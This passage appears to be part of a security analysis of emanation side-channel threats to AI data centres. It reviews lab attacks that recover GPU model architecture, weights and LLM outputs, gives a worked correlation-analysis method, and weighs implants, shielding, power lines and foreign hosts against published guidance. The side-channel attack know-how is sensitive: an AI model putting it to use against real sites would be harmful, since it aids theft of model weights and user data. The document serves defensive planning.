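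Undocumented operations wouldn't change what the known ones establish. One state listened to an ambassador through a reflected beam, and one kept bugs in another's typewriters for about eight years without being caught. The CIA had demonstrated that plain text can leave a building on a wire, so that finding doesn't depend on whether Wright told the truth about STOCKADE. The need for physical presence is also fairly well supported, because it rests on how signals fade as well as on the cases in the table. However, a secret operation could have exploited a leak that got into a long-distance channel.

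The public record can't establish that states use implants more often than antennas, prefer embassies to other targets, or avoid sites on the defender's soil. It also can't show a trend. The most recent operations in the table are public only because of leaks from one government in 2013 and 2014, so the lack of later cases is not evidence that states have given up the technique.

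## What laboratory tests have recovered from working GPUs

None of the documented operations targeted a GPU. Public knowledge about GPUs comes from university researchers who, like Bell's engineers, attacked machines they had set up themselves. They have tried to recover three things.

A neural network calculates in layers, and its architecture specifies their number, types and sizes. Someone who has both the architecture and the weights has a working copy of the model. With only the architecture, they would still have to train it. A third target is the text that users send in and the model returns, and recovering it would expose the users more than the model.

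### Architecture from several metres away

Each type of neural network layer reads and writes the GPU's memory in its own pattern. The memory's clock is a steady oscillation that radiates well, and the strength of this signal rises and falls with memory traffic. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) used this signal on an Nvidia RTX 2080, where it appears at about 1,700 megahertz.

The clock's frequency varies slightly by design, which spreads the signal's energy over a range of frequencies and helps the card meet interference limits. This also makes the signal harder to pick out of the noise. The researchers worked out the pattern of variation and reversed it. Most of the features that distinguish one layer from another then became visible in a trace taken from 2 metres away, through an office wall.

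The best current result is ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. ModelSpy uses a neural network to interpret the signal. Because radio recordings are laborious to label, the researchers first trained the network on memory traffic logs from 2,300 architectures, which software on their own GPUs could record and label automatically. They then needed radio recordings of only 260 more architectures. They tested ModelSpy on another 260 architectures outside the training data, using five consumer GPUs.

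With the antenna 1 metre away, ModelSpy identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the running time. It also got 94.0% of the hyperparameters right, the settings that fix a layer's size and shape. The first figure overstates the system's accuracy a little, because errors on layers that run quickly hardly affect it. Correcting the recovered list of layers would take, on average, about one insertion, deletion or substitution for every seven layers, and about one for every five in ResNet-101, a deep image network.

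They tested other conditions on only one of the five GPUs, an RTX 3060 Ti:

| Condition | Layer types correct | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | about 87% | 81.7% |

Xiao and colleagues describe ModelSpy as effective up to 6 metres, but they measured the 97.6% and 94.0% figures at 1 metre. At 7 metres, it labelled only 42.3% of the running time correctly. In open air, a signal loses just 3 decibels between 5 and 7 metres, so the receiver must have been close to its limit, and a somewhat better antenna could extend the range. In a preliminary test with a parabolic dish, ModelSpy worked from more than 10 metres, but the researchers did not report its accuracy.

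A thief would gain less from a leaked architecture than one might expect from these percentages. The researchers rebuilt four image networks from their leaked architectures and trained the copies on the same data as the originals. The copies came within about one percentage point of the originals. A thief copying a leading language model wouldn't have its training data and would have to pay for the training.

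ModelSpy also recognises only the kinds of layers and settings in its training examples, so an unusual design would be harder to recover. It did well on variants of BERT, an early and fairly small language model. Traces from Llama, a more recent family of models, showed recognisable features, but Xiao and colleagues didn't report reconstructing its architecture. Large models are usually spread over several GPUs, each with its own signal. The researchers suggest using several antennas to separate the signals, but leave that to future work.

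### How correlation analysis recovers a weight

An attacker can learn little about the weights from the pattern of memory traffic, because a layer normally reads the same amount of data whatever the weights' values are. Recovering the weights depends on a much fainter effect. The energy a processor uses to overwrite a stored number depends slightly on how many bits change.

A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The processor can't do this all at once, so it keeps a running total:

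s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j

Here x_j is an input, w_j is its weight and s_j is the total so far. If the attacker knows the input and the previous total, the weight is the only unknown. He can then look for it by correlation analysis:

1. He records the leakage while the model processes many different inputs that he knows.
2. He guesses a value for the weight and calculates the total that it would produce for each input.
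3. He predicts the leakage from each total, for example by counting the 1s when the total is written in binary.
4. He measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the recordings.
5. He repeats this for every plausible value and keeps the one that matches best.

In this hypothetical example, the previous total is 0, the true weight is 3 and the attacker is comparing two guesses.

| Input | Total if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s | Total if the weight is 5 | Number of 1s | Measured leakage |
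|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 2.8 |

The correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relationship. It is 0.99 for a weight of 3 and −0.08 for a weight of 5, so 3 is the better guess.

Real recordings are much noisier because a GPU performs many other operations at the same moment, so even the right guess has a correlation only just above zero. The number of traces required grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation. A correlation ten times weaker therefore requires about a hundred times as many traces.

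After finding one weight, the attacker can calculate the new running total and use it to find the next. An early mistake therefore spoils the predictions for the weights that follow.

### Weights from a probe at the chip

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security in 2025) used this method on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and robots. The researchers removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with a fan and placed a probe between capacitors near the chip. As far as they knew, nobody had previously extracted a neural network's weights from a GPU through its physical leakage.

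On the older board, which used 16-bit weights, the researchers needed up to 20 million traces, which took 10 days to record. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image network that has millions. They used the same recordings for every parameter, so the recording time did not depend on the number of weights. The analysis took about six minutes per weight, which would be 40 days for all 9,564 on a single machine, though many machines could share the work.

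The newer board used 8-bit weights and often added four products in one step. Guessing four weights together would have meant testing about 4.3 billion combinations. In one test the researchers avoided this by choosing inputs in which three of the four values were zero, so that only one weight affected the total. An attacker can do that only if he controls the layer's inputs.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) then attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that do most of the matrix multiplication in large models. The GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the leakage of one thread and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* added up the predictions for all the threads in a group that used the same weight, which turned some of that noise into signal.

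Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network on the newer Jetson board, again by setting three of every four inputs to zero. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. It compares this with the "millions" that BarraCUDA required, but BarraCUDA also needed only about 300,000 on average for 8-bit weights on the same model of board. The improvement may be smaller than the comparison implies, although Kraken dealt with a higher clock speed and more parallel hardware. Combining measurements from three moments when the GPU used the same weight helped further, and in one example the correct value ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

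At a real site, a probe like this would count as an implant. Someone would have to open the server, reach the chip and leave the probe there without overheating the GPU.

### Single weights from a metre away

The second half of *Kraken* is more relevant to an attacker outside the server. Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with public weights.

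The experiment used 4,000 different inputs, each recorded 500 times, producing 2 million traces. Each targeted total combined eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They tried this once in each of three sets of weights in the model's first layer, and the correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

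This is good evidence that information about the weights reached the antenna. If the rankings had been random, the chance of all three correct values landing in the top twelve would have been about 1 in 77 million. But the attack identified the correct value for only one of the three weights, and the paper presents them as examples, without a success rate for other weights, so they may be among the better results.

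The result also depended heavily on the assumption about the other seven weights. The researchers estimate that without it, each weight could require a search through as many as 2^44 combinations, or about 18 trillion. Even that search requires holding the rest of the sum fixed while one input varies. In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) enters the first layer as a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can't vary one number at will. The researchers suggest that the attacker might have to disturb the chip with a laser, which they say may not be very practical.

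The researchers conclude that exploiting the leakage from a distance is "not yet practical". They consider the most plausible target to be a company that adjusts only a small part of an open model, because a thief would need to recover only that part. This shortcut wouldn't work against a developer whose entire model is secret.

### Inputs and outputs

The best published result on text came from the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, rather than from a GPU. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on that processor and placed a probe on the underside of the board.

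The researchers targeted the last step before the model produces a token. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies these by a large table to score each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers turned recordings of this step into images showing how the signal's frequencies changed over time, and trained an image-recognition network on them.

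The network correctly identified words from a set of 50 medical and privacy-related terms 97.2% of the time. Unlike the attacks on weights, this attack needed only one recording of each word it identified. The researchers had first collected 2,415 recordings of each word, mostly to train the network. A spy could collect those training recordings on his own copy of the computer.

Words outside the list were much harder to recover. For 25 words that the network hadn't been trained on, the correct token was among its top 100 candidates in 67% of cases but almost never among its top five. Because the candidates tend to have related meanings, they can reveal the subject of a conversation, but they don't provide a transcript.

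Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from the hidden state, and 88.7% of the reconstructions had the correct keyword. However, every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, so the same word appeared in both the prompt and the answer. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on an ordinary question. The researchers leave GPUs to future work and expect the chips' higher clock speeds and parallel operation to make the attack more difficult.

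The public results for GPUs are more modest. In their distant recordings of the RTX 4090, Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens the model had generated, because each one takes a separate pass through the network. They also found a clear statistical difference between recordings of a fixed input and recordings of random inputs, which shows that the signal depends on the input. They did not attempt the harder task of working out an unknown input from the signal.

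### From the laboratory bench to a production rack

The table compares the conditions under which each attack worked.

| Test | Target | Position of antenna or probe | Inputs | Recordings used in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, ModelSpy | One consumer GPU | Up to 6 m | Unknown | One run, about 0.1 seconds |
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | One Jetson board | Near the chip | Known, sometimes chosen | Up to 20 million |
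| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken near the chip | One Jetson board | At the chip | Chosen | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken at a distance | One RTX 4090 | 1 m | Known | 2 million |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | One Raspberry Pi | Under the board | Unknown, but in a set format | One per word, after training |

ModelSpy was the only one of the five that worked at a distance without known inputs or many repetitions, and it recovered the least valuable of the three kinds of information.

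**Known inputs.** A spy could partly meet this condition by becoming a customer, since he would know his own prompts. But the service may process them together with other people's, on a GPU he can't identify. He would also have to know the numbers that enter the first layer, not just the words. The table that converts tokens into those numbers is public for Llama, but in a secret model it is part of what he is trying to steal.

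The attack on text has the same problem. Alhalawani and colleagues trained their network by running the victim's model on a machine they controlled, which a spy without a copy of the model can't do.

**Repeated runs.** The distant Kraken test averaged 500 recordings of each input. A customer could send the same prompt 500 times, but the service might reuse earlier results instead of repeating the calculation, or process the prompt alongside different traffic each time. The spy would also have to find the right moment in each recording. Even on their own boards, the BarraCUDA researchers spent one to two days aligning their recordings for the 16-bit weights.

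**Metal enclosures.** ModelSpy's signal escaped through the side of a desktop computer, so an ordinary case does not stop it. Server racks contain more metal, but they also have ventilation holes and cables. Horvath and colleagues say metal shielding would stop distant leakage.

The arithmetic supports them, at least for weights. A shield that weakened the signal by 40 decibels would multiply the number of traces required by 10,000, if the noise outside stayed the same. The distant Kraken test would then require 20 billion traces. At a hypothetical 10 milliseconds each, recording them would take more than six years of continuous work, and the test was only partly successful even without the shield.

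**Neighbouring processors.** Every test had a single target. A rack holds many GPUs, and for an attacker trying to recover the weights from one, the signals from the others are mostly noise. Early US policy used the same effect by having stations run ten teleprinters at once. Neighbouring GPUs might hide the model's architecture less well. Developers often split each layer across several GPUs, which then work through the same layers in step, so their signals could reinforce the pattern that ModelSpy detects. If different GPUs handle different layers, or serve different models, the signals would be harder to separate.

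The GPUs tested also differ from those in most data centres. ModelSpy and CLAIRVOYANCE relied largely on signals linked to the memory of consumer graphics cards, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board around the processor. Most data centre accelerators have their memory in the same package as the processor, where it has much shorter connections and runs at a lower clock speed. These accelerators may radiate less as a result, but only measurements could establish that.

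A limited search found no published test of this kind from 2025 or 2026 on a data centre accelerator. Horvath and colleagues expected BarraCUDA to extend to such chips at greater cost, perhaps with several probes to cover their many processing units, but did not test this. The RTX 4090 measurements made at a distance show that a large, highly parallel GPU can leak information about its weights, but not how much would leak from a closed server or whether anyone could read it there.

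## What a state attacker would need at a guarded GPU campus

University researchers worked on small budgets with a GPU on the desk in front of them. A state attacker would have far more money but much worse access. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, several years, and infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. Such an attacker can buy better antennas, a neighbouring field or a place on a contractor's payroll, but the signal will still fade just as quickly with distance.

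### A receiver at the fence

ModelSpy could read a GPU's architecture from about 6 metres away. If a campus keeps the public 600 metres from its nearest rack, an attacker outside would be a hundred times farther away, and the signal would be 40 decibels weaker, not counting losses from walls and racks.

An attacker could make up for some of this loss by averaging recordings, because a language model runs the same layers for every token. ModelSpy needed one run of about 0.1 seconds. The table shows how long the same result would take elsewhere if every recording were perfectly aligned and the noise were random.

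| Receiver position | Extra loss compared with 6 m | Runs to average | Listening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, no shield | 20 dB | 100 | 10 seconds |
| 600 m, no shield | 40 dB | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 600 m, 40 dB shield | 80 dB | 100 million | About 4 months |
| 600 m, 100 dB shield | 140 dB | 100 trillion | More than 300,000 years |

Real recordings would not line up that well, because signals too weak to see individually are hard to align and a commercial service keeps changing how it groups requests. But a larger antenna would help the attacker, and 17 minutes is short enough that a defender shouldn't rely on a fence alone to keep an architecture secret.

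The weights are much safer at 600 metres. Moving the Kraken antenna there from 1 metre would weaken the signal by about 56 decibels and raise the number of traces needed from 2 million to about 720 billion. Recording them at a hypothetical 10 milliseconds each would take more than 200 years.

A state may have easier ways to get a model's architecture, since an engineer could memorize it and take it off site. RAND (2024) considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights because it is much less information and many more employees need to know it.

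Encryption keys are a more worrying target for a receiver because they are short and one key can unlock a very large file. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 security experts, uses them as its example of what an attacker might infer from a chip's emissions. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, and the GPU experiments with distant antennas did not try to recover keys.

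Some of what an attacker wants may also be outside the campus fence. Thiergart and colleagues allow the protected network to include remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, where a stranger could be just on the other side of a wall. The weights would stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network each within a single building, but research code and experimental results would still appear on office screens. The draft therefore applies the same construction rules to offices as to data centres, and an attacker interested in research would probably try an office first.

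### Zoning, shielding and noise

TEMPEST zoning lets equipment emit more when distance or walls weaken the signal before it reaches an attacker. NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*, a vendor's page, describes Level A as suitable where an attacker may be about a metre away. Public summaries usually put the other two levels at about 20 and 100 metres. In open air, a machine in the 100-metre zone could therefore radiate 10,000 times as much power as one in the 1-metre zone without giving the attacker a stronger signal. NATO doesn't publish the emission limits, so these figures are only a guide.

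Thiergart and colleagues call for a continuous enclosure with radio shielding around Red Zones, the rooms that hold protected information. Inside these rooms, they call for a further 100 decibels of attenuation, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, for racks that process the most sensitive models. However, the draft's appendix lists both the TEMPEST zone for the rooms and the attenuation for the racks as open questions. Judging by its title, the draft's main TEMPEST reference for Red Zones is a set of laboratory requirements for testing equipment, which wouldn't explain how to build a shielded data hall.

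A GPU rack is hard to seal. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the product of a three-week research sprint at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that cooling air, heavy power cables and many optical fibres all have to pass through the enclosure. But it cites tests in which some existing enclosures reached 100 decibels of attenuation, at least between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz.

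Low-frequency magnetic fields are the hardest to block with metal. According to measurements that MIRI cites, a centimetre of copper barely weakens magnetic fields below 200 hertz but blocks them by 100 kilohertz. In another experiment, researchers sent 40 bits a second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away by varying a processor's workload. Distance protects best at these low frequencies, so a fence is very effective against this kind of leak. If the field falls with the cube of distance, moving the receiver from 1.5 to 600 metres away weakens the signal by about 156 decibels.

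An ordinary computer case offers limited protection against emanation attacks. MIRI describes BitJabber, a program that deliberately makes standard memory chips emit electromagnetic signals. Its range was about 3 metres with a metal desktop case and more than 8 metres with a glass one. By the inverse-square law, the metal case weakened the signal by only about 9 decibels or slightly more, compared with the glass one.

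The attacker would have to separate the target GPU's signal from those of the other GPUs on the campus. If 1,000 similar GPUs run unrelated work, their combined signal is about 30 decibels stronger than the target's, and with 100,000 GPUs the gap is 50 decibels. From 600 metres, all the GPUs are roughly equally far away, so a more sensitive receiver would also pick up more of the unwanted signals. An antenna with a narrow beam would exclude some of them, but at the memory clock frequency of an older Nvidia card, even a dish 11 metres across would take in a spot about 10 metres wide at that distance, which could cover many racks.

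As in a single rack, the combined emissions of many GPUs hide individual weights better than they hide a pattern of work that the GPUs share. An operator who wants dependable noise can generate it with jammers. MIRI suggests putting them inside the enclosure, where they would mask leaked signals without disturbing anyone outside.

A defender can test the shielding without catching a spy. He can run a known pattern on the GPUs and search for it with a good receiver at the fence, or turn on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out. If the receiver picks up the pattern, the shielding isn't good enough. Failing to find it shows only that this receiver couldn't detect it in the time allowed. A hidden antenna nearby would be evidence of an attempt, but the defender would still need the measurement to know what it could have picked up.

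### A beam aimed at the building

For illumination, the attacker needs a transmitter with a good path to the building and something inside whose reflection carries useful data. The best published reading of a fast data cable worked at 3 metres. If the transmitter and receiver both moved back to 600 metres, the two-way loss would be 92 decibels greater. Raising the power from the test's 20 milliwatts to the 1 kilowatt of the amplified NSA radar would offset 47 decibels of that loss. Better antennas would have to offset the remaining 45, plus any loss from shielding.

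Shielding weakens both the attacker's beam on its way in and the returning signal on its way out, so a 100-decibel enclosure would add 200 decibels of loss. Thiergart and colleagues describe radio shielding as a way to stop signals getting out and don't mention illumination, but the same metal also keeps a beam from getting in.

The attacker also needs a conductor that carries readable data. Fibre has no voltage for a retro-reflector to respond to, and the draft requires accelerators to encrypt the links between them, so a reflector on one of those links would yield only encrypted traffic. The data is unencrypted inside the accelerator, but the conductors there are very short and hard to reach. Existing accelerators don't meet all the draft's requirements, however, so some of their links may be easier targets.

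Detection favours the defender because the attacker's beam weakens over only a one-way trip to the defender's sensor, but over a round trip to the attacker's. A 1-kilowatt transmitter 600 metres away, with an antenna that concentrates its power a hundredfold, would deliver about 22 milliwatts per square metre at the building. A small sensor with an effective area of 25 square centimetres would collect about 55 microwatts, more than 10 billion times the thermal noise in a 1-megahertz band.

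A sensor can detect the beam only if it is outside the shielding and tuned to the right frequency at the right time. Somebody also has to tell the beam apart from the signals of phone masts, radars and other legitimate transmitters. An unexplained beam that keeps pointing at one hall would justify a search. A reflection that changes in step with a test pattern on the GPUs would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that data was leaving on the beam.

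### Parts, builders and repair crews

An implant avoids most of these losses because it starts inside the shield, and a state can place one before the campus is fenced. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors. They blame intense demand for a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain".

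An attacker who missed the original delivery can still try to get an altered part into the stock of replacements after the site opens. Guo and Tomlinson also report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. They treat this as a reliability problem, but it also means a constant flow of spare parts and technicians.

Inspection works best when implants are common. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered device in a random sample as

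P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the fraction of devices with an implant and n is the number inspected. About one in seven of the typewriters from the most sensitive parts of the Moscow embassy contained a bug. At that rate, inspecting 20 machines gives a 95% chance of finding one. Now suppose an attacker alters ten accelerators out of 100,000. Inspecting 1,000 gives less than a 10% chance, and reaching 95% would mean inspecting more than a quarter of the site. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every implant they look at.

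MIRI developed its inspection scheme to catch a site owner secretly running forbidden work, which could involve a lot of hardware. According to MIRI, one modern rack-scale server has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest frontier models, so a thief might need to alter only the right rack. Random sampling therefore offers weaker protection against theft than against cheating by the owner.

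In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They acknowledge that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can build in a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. X-raying a server board might reveal an added component, but it is unlikely to reveal a small change among the billions of transistors in one chip. They ask chipmakers to protect the manufacturing process, which the buyer can't easily check.

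Power and cooling equipment also enters the site, often with less scrutiny than the GPUs. IAPS names tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation as a neglected threat and considers Chinese-made components especially risky. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes another report's warning that, because data centers depend on Chinese generators and transformers, China might delay replacements after an attack. Such a delay would threaten the site's operation, but dependence on a supplier isn't evidence that the supplier has tampered with the equipment.

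Reuters reported the best-known claim about hidden hardware in power equipment in May 2025. Citing two unnamed people, it said US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters convert direct current from panels or batteries into the alternating current that buildings use. Reuters did not name the manufacturers or give the number of devices.

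If the account is right, buyers can miss a radio in equipment they have already connected to the grid. The account doesn't establish why the radios were there, and a manufacturer might install one for remote maintenance and leave it out of the manual. The concern at the time was mainly that someone could use the devices to bypass firewalls and disrupt the power supply. The account offered no evidence that the devices had collected anything from nearby computers. A radio in a battery cabinet would be useful to a spy only if a readable emanation from the computers could also reach that cabinet.

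Construction workers can put a cable, a sensor or an empty conduit behind a wall that nobody will open for years. Soviet builders did this on a large scale in the new US embassy office building in Moscow. Thiergart and colleagues want TEMPEST protection designed in from the start, and for construction they rely on the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. MIRI also worries about tunnels, and proposes placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack that would shatter if someone drilled through it from below.

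Once the site is running, the draft requires an escort for every visiting vendor, a log of what the vendor does, and at least two authorised people in the room at all times. These rules would make it hard for a repairman to spend half an hour alone with a server. They would be less effective against a repairman who unknowingly installs an altered part, because his escort would see what looked like a normal repair.

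The implant also has to get its data out. A shielded rack would weaken its radio signal like any other, though the attacker can choose the frequency and power. The implant could instead send data over the power cable, or store it until someone removes the implant with a batch of failed parts. MIRI includes smuggled flash drives among its threats, and a "broken" component sent to a repair shop could also carry data out if the site doesn't account for its waste.

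Signs of a security failure might include a component that doesn't match the record for its board, or a dead drive that never reached the shredder. Radio bursts in a shielded room would also be suspicious. The Moscow bugs hid their signals beside those of local television stations, but a properly shielded hall keeps most broadcasts out, so only the computers' noise would mask an implant's signal.

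### Power, water and cables

A campus needs a power feed, so at least one conductor always crosses the fence. To use it, the attacker needs access to the line and a leaked signal that is still readable where he taps the line.

The second requirement gets harder to meet with every machine that shares the line. Suppose a GPU's power use varies by 1 watt depending on the data it processes. That variation is one part in 100,000 on the cables of a 100-kilowatt rack, but one part in 100 million on the feed of a 100-megawatt campus, where it is mixed with fluctuations from all the other machines and the cooling plant. Power supplies and backup batteries smooth it further. Someone at the substation could perhaps see when a large training run starts and stops, but that reveals very little about the weights. A useful tap would probably have to be near the rack, where it would count as an implant.

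The draft requires dedicated power conditioning to prevent this kind of analysis. MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST filters let kilohertz signals through, because a filter that blocked them would also waste a lot of power. It suggests adding noise to the cable at those frequencies. The defender knows the noise in advance, so he can subtract it from his sensor's readings and watch for hidden signals in what remains.

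Building-control lines run to fans, pumps, alarms and temperature sensors. Currie (2023), in *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, lists control cables with power and telephone lines as conductors that need protection, though he is a director of a company that sells filters for them. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether two protected rooms can safely share power, cooling and fire-suppression systems.

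An attacker may not need to measure anything on these lines. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a small processor in each server, called a baseboard management controller, reports the server's temperature, power use and fan speed over a separate network. Someone who breaks into that network can read the figures directly. This is an ordinary software compromise that requires no antenna or tap, but the figures are much too coarse to reveal individual weights.

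Cooling water also conducts electricity, even when it is fairly pure. MIRI estimates that a hidden device applying 10 millivolts to a narrow, 2-metre column of water could in theory send 1.5 megabits a second, though its own figures for bandwidth and noise give about 1.1. MIRI acknowledges that the estimate needs independent checking. The estimate also assumes a planted transmitter, and a GPU's incidental leakage into its coolant would probably be much weaker. The remedy is to ground the water, or to break the column by letting the water fall through air into a clear tank.

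Copper network cables need to be kept apart from circuits that handle unencrypted data. Engineers have long had instructions for this, such as the Department of Defense's *RED/BLACK Engineering-Installation Guidelines*, which covers systems that process or communicate classified information. An easier option for a campus designer is to let only fibre cross the boundary.

Fibre stops electrical leakage but can still leak information in other ways. MIRI notes that a strand is less than a millimetre thick and could be hidden inside almost any solid object. Altered equipment could also send extra wavelengths of light down a legitimate fibre, and the operator's monitors might not detect them. Fibre can also act as a vibration sensor over several kilometres. MIRI's hypothetical example is a device that vibrates on purpose, which the fibre would pick up much more easily than the faint sound of a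 chip among hundreds of fans.

MIRI would close these routes by converting the light to an electrical signal and back at the edge of the enclosure, using equipment the defender controls. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on the cable. They require hardened conduit with alarms for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the protected rooms, even if it is encrypted. This is stricter than the usual rule for classified facilities.

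The operator tests the wires for failure in the same way as for reception, by running a known workload and looking for its signal on the outer side of each filter and converter. If the signal appears on the power feed, the filtering has failed. An alarm on the conduit means someone may have reached the cable, which is less serious if the cable carries nothing readable.

### Campuses abroad and the land next door

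A foreign spy at an American campus lacks the host-state advantage that the Soviets had in Moscow. If an American company builds its campus in another country, that country's government has that advantage. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it thinks they will be "especially vulnerable".

The host could help an attacker with each of the four conditions. Its officials could find a room for a receiver in a neighbouring building, or permit a transmitter that the campus had complained about. Its customs service could hold a shipment of servers for a day. The local utility may own the substation and the cable route, and local firms will supply many of the builders and electricians.

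A friendly host government might not do this, because it would be risking a very large investment and its relations with the United States. It may also have to guard against a third state that has bribed a customs officer or bought a local contractor. But the company has to rely on the host's intentions in a way it doesn't at home, and those intentions can change during the decades a campus may operate.

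MIRI designed its defences for a similar situation, in which the owner of the building is the suspect and the inspectors are guests. They include multinational guards, tamper-evident cameras and surprise inspections. But these defences depend on the owner losing everything if the inspectors catch him once. A host that copies the weights has what it wanted, even if someone finds the implant a year later.

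Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) frames the choice as which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. That is more useful than a general rule against building abroad. A campus that runs an openly available model has no secret weights to lose. If a campus runs a company's best unreleased model, its designers should assume that the host could arrange any of the four conditions outside the walls, and make the shielding, filters and inspections good enough that they don't depend on the host's help.

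A foreign buyer can gain part of the host country's advantage by purchasing land near a target. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency-mining company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell a property in Wyoming within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. The company had bought the land in 2022. The order cited the site's closeness to the base and specialised foreign equipment there that might support surveillance.

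The New York Times had reported in 2023 that Microsoft, which had a nearby data centre serving the Pentagon, warned the government about the mine. If so, a major data centre operator considered a neighbour's computers a security risk. But the order cited the missile base as the reason, and neither the order nor the article showed that anyone at the mine had collected emanations.

A cryptocurrency mining site would give a spy a legitimate reason to install racks, antennas and a large power connection, and to employ people there around the clock. But its own machines would emit radio noise that could interfere with a sensitive receiver. The site might share a substation with the data centre, but any signal from the data centre's machines would still be diluted on the large power feed.

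The timing matters more for defenders, because the government forced the sale almost two years after the purchase. If a readable signal crossed the boundary, a fraction of that time would be enough for many kinds of collection. A campus can reduce the risk by owning a wide strip of land around its halls or by watching nearby property sales. It can also shield the halls well enough that it hardly matters who the neighbour is, so the protection works before anyone finds out.

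### Current guidance

The most detailed public guidance on emanations at AI data centres comes from two documents published in 2026, which focus on different threats.

| Source | Emanations | Hardware tampering | Main suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Shielded rooms and racks, conditioned power, protected cable routes | Inspections, escorts, tamper protection for accelerators | The most capable foreign states, including their insiders |
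| MIRI | Cheaper enclosures with filters, jammers and sensors | Surprise inspections, some of which destroy hardware | The owner of the site |
| IAPS | Calls them neglected and recommends research on hardening chips | Includes cables, cooling and power systems; recommends moving supply chains away from China | States such as China and Russia |
| Guo and Tomlinson | No mention | Names hardware backdoors as a threat | Criminals, insiders and states |

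Guo and Tomlinson mention side-channel attacks only in the context of customers who share hardware or networks. They don't address emanations, partly because they cover only the computing environment and leave the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort. This division is risky because compromising emanations start in the computing environment and escape through the building. The companion guidance will have to cover them, since otherwise neither document will.

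NIST has heard from people who take emanation security seriously. Its agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) included a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for Security Level 3, a less demanding level on the same scale. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the common commercial standards and found that they rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls outside classified settings.

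The two detailed documents differ on how much shielding to buy. Thiergart and colleagues start from racks with 100 decibels of shielding inside shielded rooms. MIRI would put a cheaper enclosure around each group of eight racks and make up the difference with noise and monitoring. It estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This estimate is rough and unfinished, and it excludes guards and the cost of hardware destroyed during inspections. MIRI also aims only to keep hidden transmissions slow, but a defender protecting a short encryption key must stop slow leaks too.

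An operator couldn't simply combine the two schemes. MIRI relies on jammers, cameras and acoustic sensors close to the racks, while the SL5 draft bans wireless devices from the protected rooms, along with cameras and microphones used for collaboration. Both have good reasons for caution, since a sensor can listen for an ultrasonic bug, but an attacker who gained control of the sensor could use it as a bug.

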